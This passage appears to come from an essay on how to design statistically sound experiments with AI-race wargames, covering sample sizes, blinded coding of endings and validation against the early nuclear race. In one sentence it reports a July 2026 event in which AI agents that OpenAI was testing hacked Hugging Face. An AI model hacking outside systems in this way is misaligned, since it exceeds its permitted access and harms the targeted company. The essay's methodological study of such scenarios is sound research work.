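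This defence has limits, since indications can be wrong too. In *Professional wargaming*, Curry (2020) reviewed a sample of declassified games, from British War Office rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found significant errors. He sees this as a warning against overconfidence in how well games predict, though he still thinks better games can help prepare decision-makers. The designers of these professional wargames could learn from real battles, whereas designers of AI race games have no completed race to study, so there is little reason to expect fewer errors from them.

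A game can also be more useful for studying some questions than others. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can’t Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, argues that simulated combat near Taiwan can provide useful insight into military problems but has shortcomings as a guide to deterrence and escalation. Similarly, an AI race game might represent theft between rivals reasonably well but be a poor guide to whether the winner would choose to dominate.

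### A study that would be informative

A count of endings is most useful for comparing versions of a game, as in the earlier example of agreements with and without inspections. The AI Futures Project compared games with more and less cautious governments, but it played each version only once.

A proper experiment would change one assumption at a time. For example, the leader could start three months ahead in half of the games and twelve months ahead in the other half, with everything else the same. The turns would have to be short enough for a three-month lead to register. The organisers would assign groups to the two versions at random, so that experienced players didn't all end up in one. Each facilitator would run both versions equally often, so a facilitator who favoured dramatic endings would raise the count in both versions, and much of the bias would cancel out.

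The number of games needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

games, where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares in the two versions and p̄ is their average. If a longer lead raised the share of games with a dominant actor from 20% to 60%, the study would need 23 games per version, or 46 in all. That is about the size of the whole Intelligence Rising series, which took nearly four years and almost 200 hours of play. A rise from 10% to 30% would take 62 games per version. At the same pace, the 124 games would require about 575 hours of play and, with 8 to 12 people in each, between 1,000 and 1,500 players.

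Costs like these probably explain why nobody has done it. They are also a reason to study large effects first and to use shorter games. Rubel notes that most wargames are played only once, but that researchers have run simplified games many times in experiments that produce valid statistical data. He thinks a game can be more useful if it leaves out parts of reality that have little to do with its purpose. A study of leads could probably leave out elections and autonomous weapons.

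The organisers should define each ending in writing before the first game, because an organiser who chooses definitions after seeing the endings can nearly always find one that seems to support a favourite theory. They would need a test for when allies count as one actor, a rule for treaties that nobody has verified, and a fixed period of play after the first team deploys RTAI. They should also record what they expect to find. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which tests ways of using AI systems as judges in exercises, recorded its predictions before the first results and scored each one afterwards.

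People who didn't run the games should then classify the endings, without knowing which version each group played. Otherwise, a coder who expects long leads to produce domination may see it in an ambiguous ending. At least two coders should read every record, and the organisers should compare their agreement with what chance would produce. If two coders each labelled 10% of endings "one dominant actor" at random, they would still agree 82% of the time, because both would usually choose the more common label. Blinding will never be perfect, since a transcript may reveal how far ahead the leader began, but coders could work from an account of the last few turns with such details removed.

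The organisers should also check that players understood the game. Before interpreting a language model's choices as strategy, *Humans Are More Diverse* tests whether the model can recall the rules, reconstruct the current state and calculate the final result. A five-minute quiz could test human players in the same way, and might have caught the misunderstanding about secret actions.

Adjudication deserves a separate test. *Thumb on the scale* uses a six-turn exercise with seven roles. The exercise concerns a real event from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players follow a fixed script in 18 of the 21 runs, so nobody in those runs reacts to a ruling. Organisers of race games could likewise give the same scripted moves to ten facilitators. Differences between the endings would then come from the dice or the facilitators,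 and repeating the script with fixed dice rolls would separate the two. The results would also help replace the assumed correlation of 0.2 with a measured one.

Several teams should run the comparison, each with rules they write separately. If a longer lead had no real effect and each design was equally likely to err in either direction, three independent designs would all show more domination one time in eight, and five designs one time in 32. Agreement between them would therefore be much stronger evidence than another hundred games of one design. If they disagreed, researchers could look for the rule that caused the difference.

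Changing one assumption at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. For example, a long lead may produce domination only when rivals can't steal the technology. After the simple comparisons, organisers could run all four combinations of short or long leads and easy or difficult theft. Measuring the combined effect reliably would take many more games, so this makes sense only for assumptions that have already proved important.

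Small Wars Journal's *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming* warns that repeated games can give biased results if the model lacks something essential, and suggests testing the model on a historical battle whose outcome is known. The closest equivalent for an AI race might be the early nuclear race. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, four years before the Soviet Union, but didn't use that time to take control of the world. One historical case can't validate a game, and players who recognised it would know how it ended. But if a disguised version regularly gave the first country permanent dominance, the designers would have good reason to suspect that their rules overstate the value of finishing first.
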